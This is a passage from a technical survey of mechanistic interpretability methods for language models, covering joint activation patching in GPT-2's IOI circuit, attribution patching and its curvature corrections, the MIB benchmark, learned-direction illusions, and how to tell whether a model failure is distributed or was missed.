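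T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The second bracket is B's ordinary patching effect, and the first is its effect after A has changed. If T is zero, the effect is the same in both cases. Ordinary patching provides neither term in the first bracket, because B recomputes whenever the researcher patches A alone, so the test needs two extra runs for each pair of values.

One test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small used four S-inhibition heads as A and the three name movers as B. Across three prompts, 31 of the 36 combinations of prompt and head pair passed a check for a measurable signal, and each of these runs covered 256 joint states. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, or 0.007 logits. This figure is a root mean square over the states, but the largest deviation within a run had a median of 17.4%.

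Measuring the missing states was much more informative than extrapolating to them. A cubic model that Kadu and colleagues fitted to the single-patch data predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, while a prediction of zero would have been off by 0.010.

A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small effect in all eight sentence templates. It also included a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task, but most of the contrasts for these control heads were too close to numerical noise to interpret. Kadu and colleagues still call the overall result exploratory because the registered rule required every criterion to pass. The replication is nevertheless direct evidence that some single-component effects can be reused after another component changes.

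The result does not mean that S-inhibition heads and name movers work independently. The test forces the name mover's output, so it leaves out the main way in which S-inhibition heads act, which is by changing what the name movers attend to. A toy case shows the difference. Suppose B copies A and the output equals B. Noising A, B or both lowers the output by 1 each time, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 2 = −1. But with A and B both forced, B has the same effect whatever A does, and T is zero. More generally, if A lies upstream of B and u and v are their failing-run outputs,

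xINT(A, B) = [Y(u, B recomputed) − Y(u, 0)] − T

The bracketed term is the part of A's effect that passes through B. A large cross-interaction can therefore arise entirely because one component passes on another's signal. In a repair, setting the outputs of both heads could have nearly additive effects, while changing only the earlier head could also change the later one.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic effects

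A signed interaction score has another weakness, which is that cooperation and duplication can cancel out in it. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measure them separately. They ablate a chosen pool of components and then restore one of them in every possible context, where a context is a set of other components from the pool that are already in place. The gain is the improvement that restoring the component brings. Three gains define its profile:

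- Unique effect: U = lowest gain in any context
- Redundancy: R = gain when restored alone − lowest gain
- Synergy: S = highest gain in any context − gain when restored alone

The three add up to the highest gain. U can be negative, which means that in some contexts the component makes the output worse.

Aghilar and colleagues show that one signed number per pair can be inadequate, using an example with three random inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing any two inputs does not help predict the output unless the third is also known. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair and so miss the effect, while others spread it over the pairs as values of +1/4 or −1/4. Each input's profile is U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2, which correctly identifies pure synergy but does not show which other inputs that input needs.

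They then took ten heads from the IOI circuit and tested all 1,024 subsets, replacing ablated heads with averages. Gains here are increases in the logit difference:

| Head | Group | Gain alone | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | +0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | +0.467 | +0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
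| 5.5 | Induction | +0.369 | +0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

Restoring head 10.0 alone makes the output worse, but in its best context (the most favourable set of other restored components) it adds 0.783 to the logit difference. Head 4.11 appears irrelevant alone but adds 0.441 in its best context. Head 9.6 adds barely more in its best context than it does alone, and in its worst context restoring it lowers the logit difference by 1.214.

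The profile depends on which heads are in the pool. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, the gain from head 8.6 alone fell from 0.467 to 0.017, and its synergy rose to 2.568. The scores also describe the best and worst contexts, which may not resemble any that occur in a normal run or in the failure under study.

When applied to pairs of heads, the method found mostly synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads (0.383, compared with 0.003 for redundancy). This agrees with the negative cross-interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, since both results describe components that depend on each other. The one pair that combined a duplicate-token head with an induction head showed only redundancy (0.226). Both of these heads detect the repeated name.

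Aghilar and colleagues also describe pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but their results barely support this. In the ten-head analysis, synergy exceeded redundancy among both the name movers (0.272 versus 0.165) and the S-inhibition heads (0.200 versus 0.039). With 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher in both groups. A shared role is therefore weak evidence that one head can replace another.

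### The cost of searching for sets

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. The times below assume 1,000 prompts per set and a computer that processes 1,000 prompts a second:

| Sets of heads in GPT-2 small | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 2.4 minutes |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 2.9 hours |
| Triples | 487,344 | 5.6 days |
| Sets of four | 17,178,876 | 199 days |

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples, and each run takes longer. Better hardware helps only up to a point. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes, finding the smallest circuit for a task is a computationally intractable problem. Researchers therefore restrict the search, and each restriction can hide certain kinds of cause:

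| Strategy in GPT-2 small | Sets to test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of the seven IOI groups | 127 | Differences within a group, and heads outside the groups |
| Spans of two or four neighbouring layers | 20 | Which heads matter, and causes spread over distant layers |
| Greedy addition of ten heads | 1,395 | Heads that help only in combination |
| Conditioning on the removal of the three name movers | 283 | Backups for any other heads |

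Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by grouping components according to their roles, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest automating the grouping. However, the roles are usually unknown when a failure is unexplained, and even a documented group such as the backup heads may not behave uniformly.

Patching spans of layers requires no such knowledge. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read values from bar charts, patches every run of two or four consecutive layers. This can reveal information spread over neighbouring layers, but a larger effect for a wider span does not show that every layer in it does the same thing. Spans are also less suited to failures that involve non-adjacent layers. Liu tested all 560 combinations of three attention layers in Pythia-1B, and the best two were layers 7, 8 and 11 (125.4% recovery) and layers 7, 10 and 11 (113.5%).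 A span covering either combination would have to run from layer 7 to layer 11, and so would also include layer 9, which is in neither.

Liu's results also show the limits of choosing components by their separate scores. Choosing the three layers with the highest single recoveries (7, 10 and 11) would give the second-best combination and miss layer 8, which recovered less than 11% alone. The loss in recovery is small here, but searching the combinations was still a worthwhile check, since the average combination recovered only 18.0%.

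Greedy addition improves on this by measuring again after every choice. In *LAWFUL* (2026), the search repeatedly adds whichever component best helps the circuit reproduce the behaviour, then tries removing components that are no longer needed, in eight random orders. The search cannot remove any single newly added component from the result, but a smaller circuit may still exist. A greedy search that starts from the failing run can also miss both halves of an AND gate, as a denoising sweep does. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) raises a similar concern about building circuits backwards from the output one connection at a time, which is fast but relies on local decisions.

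Gong and colleagues take the opposite approach: they start by removing a set of components the analyst already suspects, then test the other components with that set removed. Testing the 141 candidates against each of the three name movers separately would mean testing 423 pairs, and would still miss effects that appear only when two or three name movers are removed together.

A search can also learn which sets to test. The method in *Slaying the Hydra* gives each head an adjustable score, draws sets that are more likely to include high-scoring heads, and raises the scores of heads whose sets do the most damage when noised. It begins with large sets, which can expose joint effects, and moves to smaller ones to separate the heads that matter from the rest. On all three models tested, this schedule worked better than training on single heads throughout. Training took 14 to 16 minutes on the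 slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head separately. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than separate noising.

The gain in accuracy was small. Over fifteen combinations of model and task, the method's default settings gave an average kill score of 0.65, compared with 0.64 for ranking heads by the effect of noising each one separately. Both had a faithfulness score of 0.59. These averages give extra weight to small circuits. The models mostly get these tasks right, but a joint search could help more with failures like Liu's, where no single head recovers much, or less if the cause involves so many components that no small set stands out.

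## Faster estimates and learned directions

Even patching components one at a time can take too long in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, and exact patching needs a separate run for each. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from a gradient. Researchers have also patched one learned direction within a component instead of the whole component. Both methods can locate a failure in the wrong place.

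### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Let Y(a) be the metric as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that a patch would make to it. Exact patching measures

Δ = Y(a + δ) − Y(a)

and attribution patching estimates this as

Δ̂ = ∇Y(a) · δ

The gradient, ∇Y(a), describes how fast the metric changes as each entry of a changes. One backward pass computes it for every component, so a pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

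The estimate is exact if Y changes linearly between a and a + δ, but attention weights often don't. If a patch changes the score s that a head gives one token, relative to fixed scores for the others, the token's attention weight is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose s is 8 in the run being patched and −2 in the other run. The patch lowers the weight from almost 1 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at s = 8 is only 0.0003, so the estimate is −0.003. Patching in the opposite direction uses the slope at s = −2 and gives an estimate of +1.05, compared with a true change of +0.88. The component therefore looks irrelevant or slightly too important, depending on which run is patched.

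The estimate can also be exactly zero. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives −1 in the failing run and +2 in the working run, so its output should rise from 0 to 2. The slope at −1 is zero, so if an earlier head affects the answer only through this neuron, the head's denoising estimate will be zero even when restoring it would repair the failure.

### Two kinds of false negative

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components, one of which is saturated attention, as in the first example. To address this, they recompute the attention weights exactly after each change to a head's inputs and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every head takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

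The other reason is that a component's direct effect can nearly cancel its effect through later layers. If the two are +1 and −0.9, the total is +0.1, but a 10% error in the second, giving −0.99, shrinks the estimate to +0.01. To disrupt such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues run one extra backward pass per layer, with the gradient blocked at that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They call the method with both corrections AtP\*.

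They recommend using the estimates only to choose which components to patch exactly. Patching the highest-ranked components removes false positives, and patching random subsets of the rest helps to estimate an upper bound on any missed effect. They also take absolute values before averaging over prompts, so that a component isn't ranked too low because it helps on some prompts and harms on others.

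### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, which corrections close to the patched component leave out. In three model families, the curvature of the metric through the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

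Δ ≈ ∇Y(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of Y. The added term needs only one more backward pass, because the computer never has to construct H itself. Dividing its size by that of the original estimate gives a reliability score:

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A score close to zero suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score around 1 means that curvature could change the estimate's size or sign.

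In the attention example, R̃ is about 5, so the diagnostic works, but the correction fails because it moves the estimate only from −0.003 to −0.02. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K smaller steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each one, which reduces the upper limit on the error in proportion to 1/K². Five steps give −0.95 in this example, reasonably close to −0.88.

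They tested the method on models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
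| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia-410M on IOI, where it overshot and doubled the error. The gains on factual recall were small, and errors of around half the range remained after five steps.

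In Zhang and Wang's experiment, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4.11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit. The head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The head had a reliability score of 1.32, and the one-step correction raised its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. Such gains mostly affect heads near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit. The correction hardly changed agreement with the exact ranking of all heads.

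On GPT-2 small's IOI task, correcting only the components with high reliability scores achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, in 28% of the time. In Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

The correction also covers only the effect of patching each component alone. Estimating joint effects to the same order would require another term, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, for every pair of components. Even a perfect correction would therefore miss everything about a distributed failure that single-component patching misses.

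### When the estimates are good enough

Attribution patching can agree closely with exact patching, including on which heads have the largest effects. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-70B, using a task in which the model completes abstract patterns such as AAABAAA. The estimated and exact effects of individual heads correlated at 0.983. The two methods' top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, and their top 150 by 91%.

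The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. A few large effects can dominate an ordinary correlation, while a rank correlation gives equal weight to the order of the many heads with small effects. So the estimates would probably find a failure's cause in a few strong heads, but be much less reliable for a cause spread over hundreds of weak ones. Pinier and colleagues validated the estimates on only one model and caution that the full rankings are not interchangeable.

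A small number of exact measurements can also improve the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They patch a representative sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimate for every component they have not measured. They use the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this method reduced the average error for neurons by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

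The sample has to be representative. Using the median error of the components with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts. For factual recall, this cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in two models, without any exact patches on the new prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. These corrections rely on errors recurring, so they are risky for a failure whose cause changes from prompt to prompt.

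### How MIB compares methods

Close agreement with exact patching does not guarantee a good circuit. *MIB* tests the circuits themselves. For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measures how much of the model's behaviour each one preserves:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Two scores summarise the curve of f against circuit size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so zero is best.

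If a circuit leaves out a component that pushes the model towards the wrong answer, f can rise above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. CMD is better suited to explaining a failure, because the circuit should then include the components that cause it.

*MIB* covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. It also includes a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit. For this model, the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. These are some of the results:

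| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, along the inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, along the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

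Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the two runs, so a flat region at one end has less influence. The version that interpolates between the inputs performed best overall.

Exact patching did much worse than its approximation in two of the three CMD columns, and worse than random scores on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests this happened because exact patching was too slow to run on as many examples, and because it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Zhang and Wang note that integrated gradients that change all activations at once include the effects of interactions between components. This makes them poor estimates of single patches, but could help when choosing a set of components.

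Zhang and Wang tested their five-step correction in six settings on *MIB*. In five of them, it beat both attribution patching and integrated gradients along the inputs on both scores. Better single-component estimates can therefore improve circuits, although all of these tests used tasks where the circuit is supposed to reproduce normal behaviour.

### What compiled models leave out

As described earlier, most transformers compiled with Tracr have no measurable interaction effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that even in the 30 of 129 programs that do, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Success on compiled models is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a distributed cause, although failure would be a serious warning.

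The known circuit in *MIB* comes from a trained model, so this objection does not apply to it directly, but it is only one circuit for one task.

### A direction that changes behaviour through a dormant pathway

An attention head or MLP block can carry several kinds of information at once, so patching all of it may be too coarse. To patch only along a direction v of length 1, a researcher replaces the activation b in the current run with

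b + (v·a − v·b) v

where a is the activation from the other run. This changes how far the activation extends along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone. DAS, the method that Grant and colleagues modified, trains v so that the patch has a chosen effect on the output.

DAS performs well on *MIB*, which also tests how well methods locate a particular variable. In Gemma-2 2B, one such variable was the position of the correct option in a science question. Averaged over layers, swapping the direction DAS learned produced the predicted answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for features from a sparse autoencoder and 43% for the whole vector. But these scores measure only whether the swap has the intended effect, and a direction can have that effect without being part of the model's normal computation.

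Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Three hidden units take the values

h = (x, 0, x)

and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

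Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in values from a run on x = 5. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1, while patching h₃ changes it to 5. The researcher can also patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so this patch adds (2, 2, 0) and changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), a state that no input produces. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when patching h₃, although this patch leaves h₃ unchanged. The difference between the runs comes from the disconnected unit, h₁, and affects the output through the dormant unit, h₂.

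MLP blocks offer plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each one has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the direction that carries the order of the names in IOI prompts. They searched the MLP block in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but has no significant role in the known circuit, and the residual stream just after it. The figures show how much each patch reduced the logit difference, where more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average:

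| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 14% |

In the MLP block, the direction had a substantial effect, but most of it vanished when the part that cannot influence the output was removed. Patching the whole block slightly helped the model. No part of the residual stream is completely disconnected from the output, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the three name movers don't use to compute where to attend. This made little difference. DAS can therefore find faithful directions too, and the same checks help to distinguish them from unfaithful ones.

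The MLP result held on test prompts with new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting does not explain it. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, and showed that small weight edits can work in nearly the same way. Changing a fact by editing an MLP block is therefore weak evidence that the block stored that fact.

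### The dispute over what counts as an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition is too broad, since intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. A test based on it could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, but they credit the examples with advancing the field.

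The toy network shows why the definition is hard to settle. Its hidden activity can be split along three other perpendicular directions: v, u = (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃. For an input x, these contribute x, −x and x to the output. One could say that h₃ carries the signal while v and u cancel, or equally that v carries it while u and h₃ cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, but argue that it is real in a transformer, where the second description would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that almost every MLP block between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that cancel perfectly.

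The disagreement is therefore partly about which description of a network is right and partly about whether better training would avoid such directions. The second question is easier to test. A researcher could train DAS with Grant and colleagues' penalty on divergent activations and see whether it still finds an effective direction in the layer 8 MLP block.

The measurements in the table hold whatever the MLP direction's normal role in the model. The direction may be useful for changing the model's behaviour, but finding the cause of a failure requires more evidence, because patching the whole block has no comparable effect and most of the direction's influence depends on activity that does not reach the rest of the model.

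## Deciding whether a failure is distributed or was missed

When no single-component patch restores the right answer, the failure may be distributed across many components, or the experiment may have missed a localised cause. Either way, every component scores low. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to show that the patches would have detected a localised cause, and then find positive evidence that several components contribute to the failure.

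### Three models and three labels

*Fragile Reasoning* infers a type of failure directly from patching scores, so it is a good test of that inference. The study uses 677 pairs of problems built from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. Each pair contains an original problem and a harmless rewording, which either changes the characters' names or writes the numbers in another format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". A failure is a pair in which the model solves the original but not the rewording. For the first 60 failures of each model, the researchers copied the residual stream from the original problem into the reworded one, layer by layer, at the token positions where the two differ.

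| Model | Failures among all pairs | Rescued by patching | Label | Best repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | Localised | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | Distributed | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | Entangled | 7.2% |

Recovery is the share of failures that patching corrects, not the share of a metric gap that it closes. Llama's recovery is above 0.5, the threshold for localised failures, while Mistral's and Qwen's are below 0.1. Mistral and Qwen get different labels because zeroing attention outputs corrected more failures than zeroing MLP outputs in Mistral, but fewer in Qwen. A model with recovery between 0.1 and 0.5 would get no label.

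The researchers then checked whether the labels predict how hard a failure is to repair. Their best method was steering, which added the average difference between activations on original and reworded problems. It corrected 27 of 222 failures in Llama, 16 of 305 in Mistral and 14 of 195 in Qwen. Fine-tuning a few selected layers corrected 25, 15 and 14 respectively. In Qwen they also tried rank-one editing, which Meng and colleagues used to rewrite single facts in an MLP block. Most of the resulting answers were malformed, and recovery was −1.1%, a net loss of 2 problems in 180.

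### How much the labels can bear

Each label rests on one model, so any other difference between the models could explain the results. The repair rates add little support, since a random ordering of three models would put Llama first one time in three. On a standard test for two proportions, the gap in steering between Llama and Mistral is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.004). The gap between Llama and Qwen is less certain (p ≈ 0.09), and Mistral and Qwen are too close to separate. The layers chosen also differed between models, and only Qwen underwent rank-one editing, which Llama's localised failures might also have resisted.

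The distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" depends on even smaller differences. Zeroing the attention output of a single layer rescued 27 of Mistral's 60 failures, and zeroing an MLP output rescued 21. In Qwen the numbers were 24 and 29. Different results on a handful of problems would have swapped the two models' labels.

Ablating one layer often corrected the answer in both models, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the failures have no single point of weakness. The patching and ablation results may differ because the patch changed only the reworded tokens, while the ablation removed a layer's whole attention or MLP output. Patching could therefore miss a component that causes the failure at later tokens, even if ablation detects it.

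A more serious reason to doubt the low scores is that patches in the first layers should rescue most failures, wherever the cause lies. Replacing the differing tokens at the very start of the network in effect gives the model the original problem, which by definition it solves. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) makes this point about its own early-layer patches, which come close to replacing the difference in the input. In Qwen, no layer rescued a single failure, which suggests a problem with the patch, such as misaligned positions after a rewording that changes the number of tokens. The same reasoning weakens the result for Llama, because if most of its 43 rescues came from early layers, they would show that the patch undid the rewording, not that the fault was in those layers.

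Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, ran the check that is missing here, on GSM8K problems with typos. They patched every layer at once to find the ceiling on how many failures their procedure could rescue. It was 90% for Llama-3-8B, 67% for Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% for a later version of Mistral-7B, where it varied between runs. A cause that spreads across layers cannot explain the remaining failures, because the patch covered all the layers. Labiosa and colleagues treat a low ceiling as a sign that patching is unreliable on that model, and they trust single-layer results only when the ceiling is at least 80%, which only Llama reaches among these three models.

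A ceiling of 67% would still allow about 40 rescues in 60, so it does not explain why Qwen had none. But it does show that another team also had trouble patching the models labelled "distributed" and "entangled". In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the ceiling was 85.0% and patching the best single layer rescued 82.1% of failures caused by typos, so resistance to patching is probably not a fixed property of the Qwen family.

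### Rescues that come from searching

Positive results need checking too, because a researcher who tries many layers has many chances to correct an answer by accident. If a meaningless disturbance succeeds with probability p at each of L layers, and the layers are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 2% and L = 32, this is 48%, almost enough to call a failure localised under the 0.5 threshold. Real layers are not independent, so the exact figure would differ, but the problem remains. The ablation counts in *Fragile Reasoning* include a failure if any layer rescues it. In Mistral, the average failure had 1.13 rescuing attention layers out of 32, or about 3.5% per layer. Without a random control, we cannot know how many of these rescues depended on what the ablation removed.

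Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) show in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* how much searching over many patches can raise the success rate. They inserted activations from individual tokens of a model's step-by-step solution into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least one patch gave the right answer for 99.5% of GSM8K problems, but the average success rate at any one layer was only 18.2% to 32.7%.

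They also took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced each inserted activation with a random vector of the same length. The model still answered correctly in 20.7% of cases. Some of these may be problems it could solve without a patch, since it answered 8.7% correctly on its own. In Labiosa and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, a random patch corrected 20.5% of failures. Random disturbances can therefore correct a substantial share of wrong answers in multi-step arithmetic, which makes it stranger that the Qwen patches in *Fragile Reasoning* corrected none.

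### A null result from a patch that should have worked

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* is more careful about its null result but has a similar difficulty. The experiment appends either the right or the wrong one-token answer to a question. It then copies the residual stream at one layer from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run and measures how much the right token's logit recovers. Average recovery was about zero in LLaMA-2 13B. In Mistral 7B it reached 0.32 on questions that require a specialist rule, with a standard deviation of 0.96.

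A third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, recovered fully at every layer, and the paper excludes it because a patch at the first layer supposedly cannot restore the answer. In this design, it should. The two runs share every token except the last, and a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so all earlier positions have identical states in both runs. Replacing the last position's state at any layer with the one from the right-answer run therefore makes the rest of the computation identical to that run, and recovery should be exactly 1.

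None of the three models shows this. Even StableLM overshot, averaging 1.38 on one group of questions. The near-zero results therefore point to a fault in the patch or a difference between the runs that the description omits. The sample answers in the paper's appendix are whole sentences. If the experiment used answers like these, the runs would differ at several positions, and patching only the last position would leave the others unchanged.

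The paper documents how easily such faults go unnoticed. Its software used hooks, which are functions that run whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. In recent versions of a popular library, asking the model to return its hidden states adds more hooks to the same layers. The two sets could trigger each other in an endless loop or return invalid numbers without an error message. In StableLM, the code also took saved activations from the wrong point in the network.

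The paper lists several tests that its conclusion still needs:

- patching spans of consecutive layers;
- intervening on individual directions in the residual stream;
- ablating components with activations from other prompts;
- rerunning StableLM with corrected code;
- appending an unrelated token of similar frequency, to separate the rejection of a wrong fact from the model's adjustment to any forced token.

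These could help to distinguish a distributed cause from a hidden local one, but only after the basic patch gives a recovery of 1.

### A recovery that was certain in advance

A patch can also succeed for reasons unrelated to where the cause is. In *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, Bahador (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 9,958 medical abstracts and patched one layer at a time. Patching the final output layer restored 100% of the logit difference on a question about the meaning of an abbreviation. Patching the first feedforward layer restored a reported 56% on a question about what a brain-wave pattern is associated with. Bahador concluded that definitions are localised and associations are distributed.

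A patch at the end of the network restores any answer, so patching there would have given 100% for the association question too. The comparison therefore reflects the choice of layer rather than the type of knowledge. The paper also presents only one question of each type.

The other percentages are also wrong by the paper's own formula. The 56% comes from a logit difference of 0.43 after patching, compared with −0.34 in the failing run and 0.76 in the working run, so recovery should be (0.43 + 0.34) / (0.76 + 0.34) = 70%. In another experiment on the same question, the reported recovery of 13.6% is the share of the gap that remained, so the patch recovered 86%. Bahador attributes this supposedly weak effect to low-level features in a convolutional layer, but GPT-2 has no such layers. The dimensions in the paper match the first part of an MLP block, the same kind of layer that gave the 56%.

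### Cumulative curves

A cumulative curve can provide positive evidence for a distributed cause. The researcher ranks components by their individual recovery, patches them cumulatively in that order, and plots recovery R(k) against the number patched, k. If ten heads contribute equally and additively, R(k) rises by 0.1 with each head. If one component is enough, the curve reaches 1 immediately. If recovery requires two components together, the curve stays at zero until both are patched, which may happen late because neither has any effect alone and the ranking may place them low.

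The ranked curve should be compared with a baseline curve for random sets of the same size. If the ten equal contributors are among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a random set of k heads recovers a fraction k/144 on average, and the ranked curve at first rises about 14 times as fast. If all 144 heads contribute equally, the two curves coincide. A large gap is therefore evidence that a limited group of heads is responsible, while a small gap suggests that either the cause is diffuse or the ranking is uninformative.

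Liu's study of prompts whose examples all have the label "cat" gives an example of a limited group. In Pythia-1B, the best four heads together recovered 87.6%, and the best eight recovered 129.8%, overshooting the working run. High recovery therefore does not prove that a set is complete, because the set may push the answer too far while leaving out components that counteract it.

Liu's layer tests include the missing baselines. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching the best three attention layers recovered 41.9% of the effect, less than half as much as patching the best five. Patching all 16 recovered 100%, so the procedure could restore the full effect. In Pythia-1B, only 1.4% of all three-layer sets recovered more than 80%. The chosen three recovered at least 95.3% in each of four tests on other orderings of the examples, although one test shared some data with the search. These results are good evidence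 that several layers, but not most, share the cause.

Removing the heads did not fix the failure. The probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy fell on prompts with mixed labels. Liu applies this finding to the four heads in the discussion, but the heads ablated in the results were selected by a different method, and only one of that method's top two is among the four. Liu concludes that other pathways compensate. The heads may also promote whichever label the examples supply, so that the model needs them to output "dog" as well as "cat". Zeroing them would then remove the wrong signal without supplying the right one.

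A failed ablation does not contradict a successful patch. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the two can disagree completely when components are redundant, as in the OR case described earlier.

### An order for the tests

The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort and end with the most detailed, and each makes the next easier to interpret. The researcher should first divide the failing prompts into one group for choosing components and another for testing them. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), for example, chose layers on 128 questions and measured the effects on 512 others.

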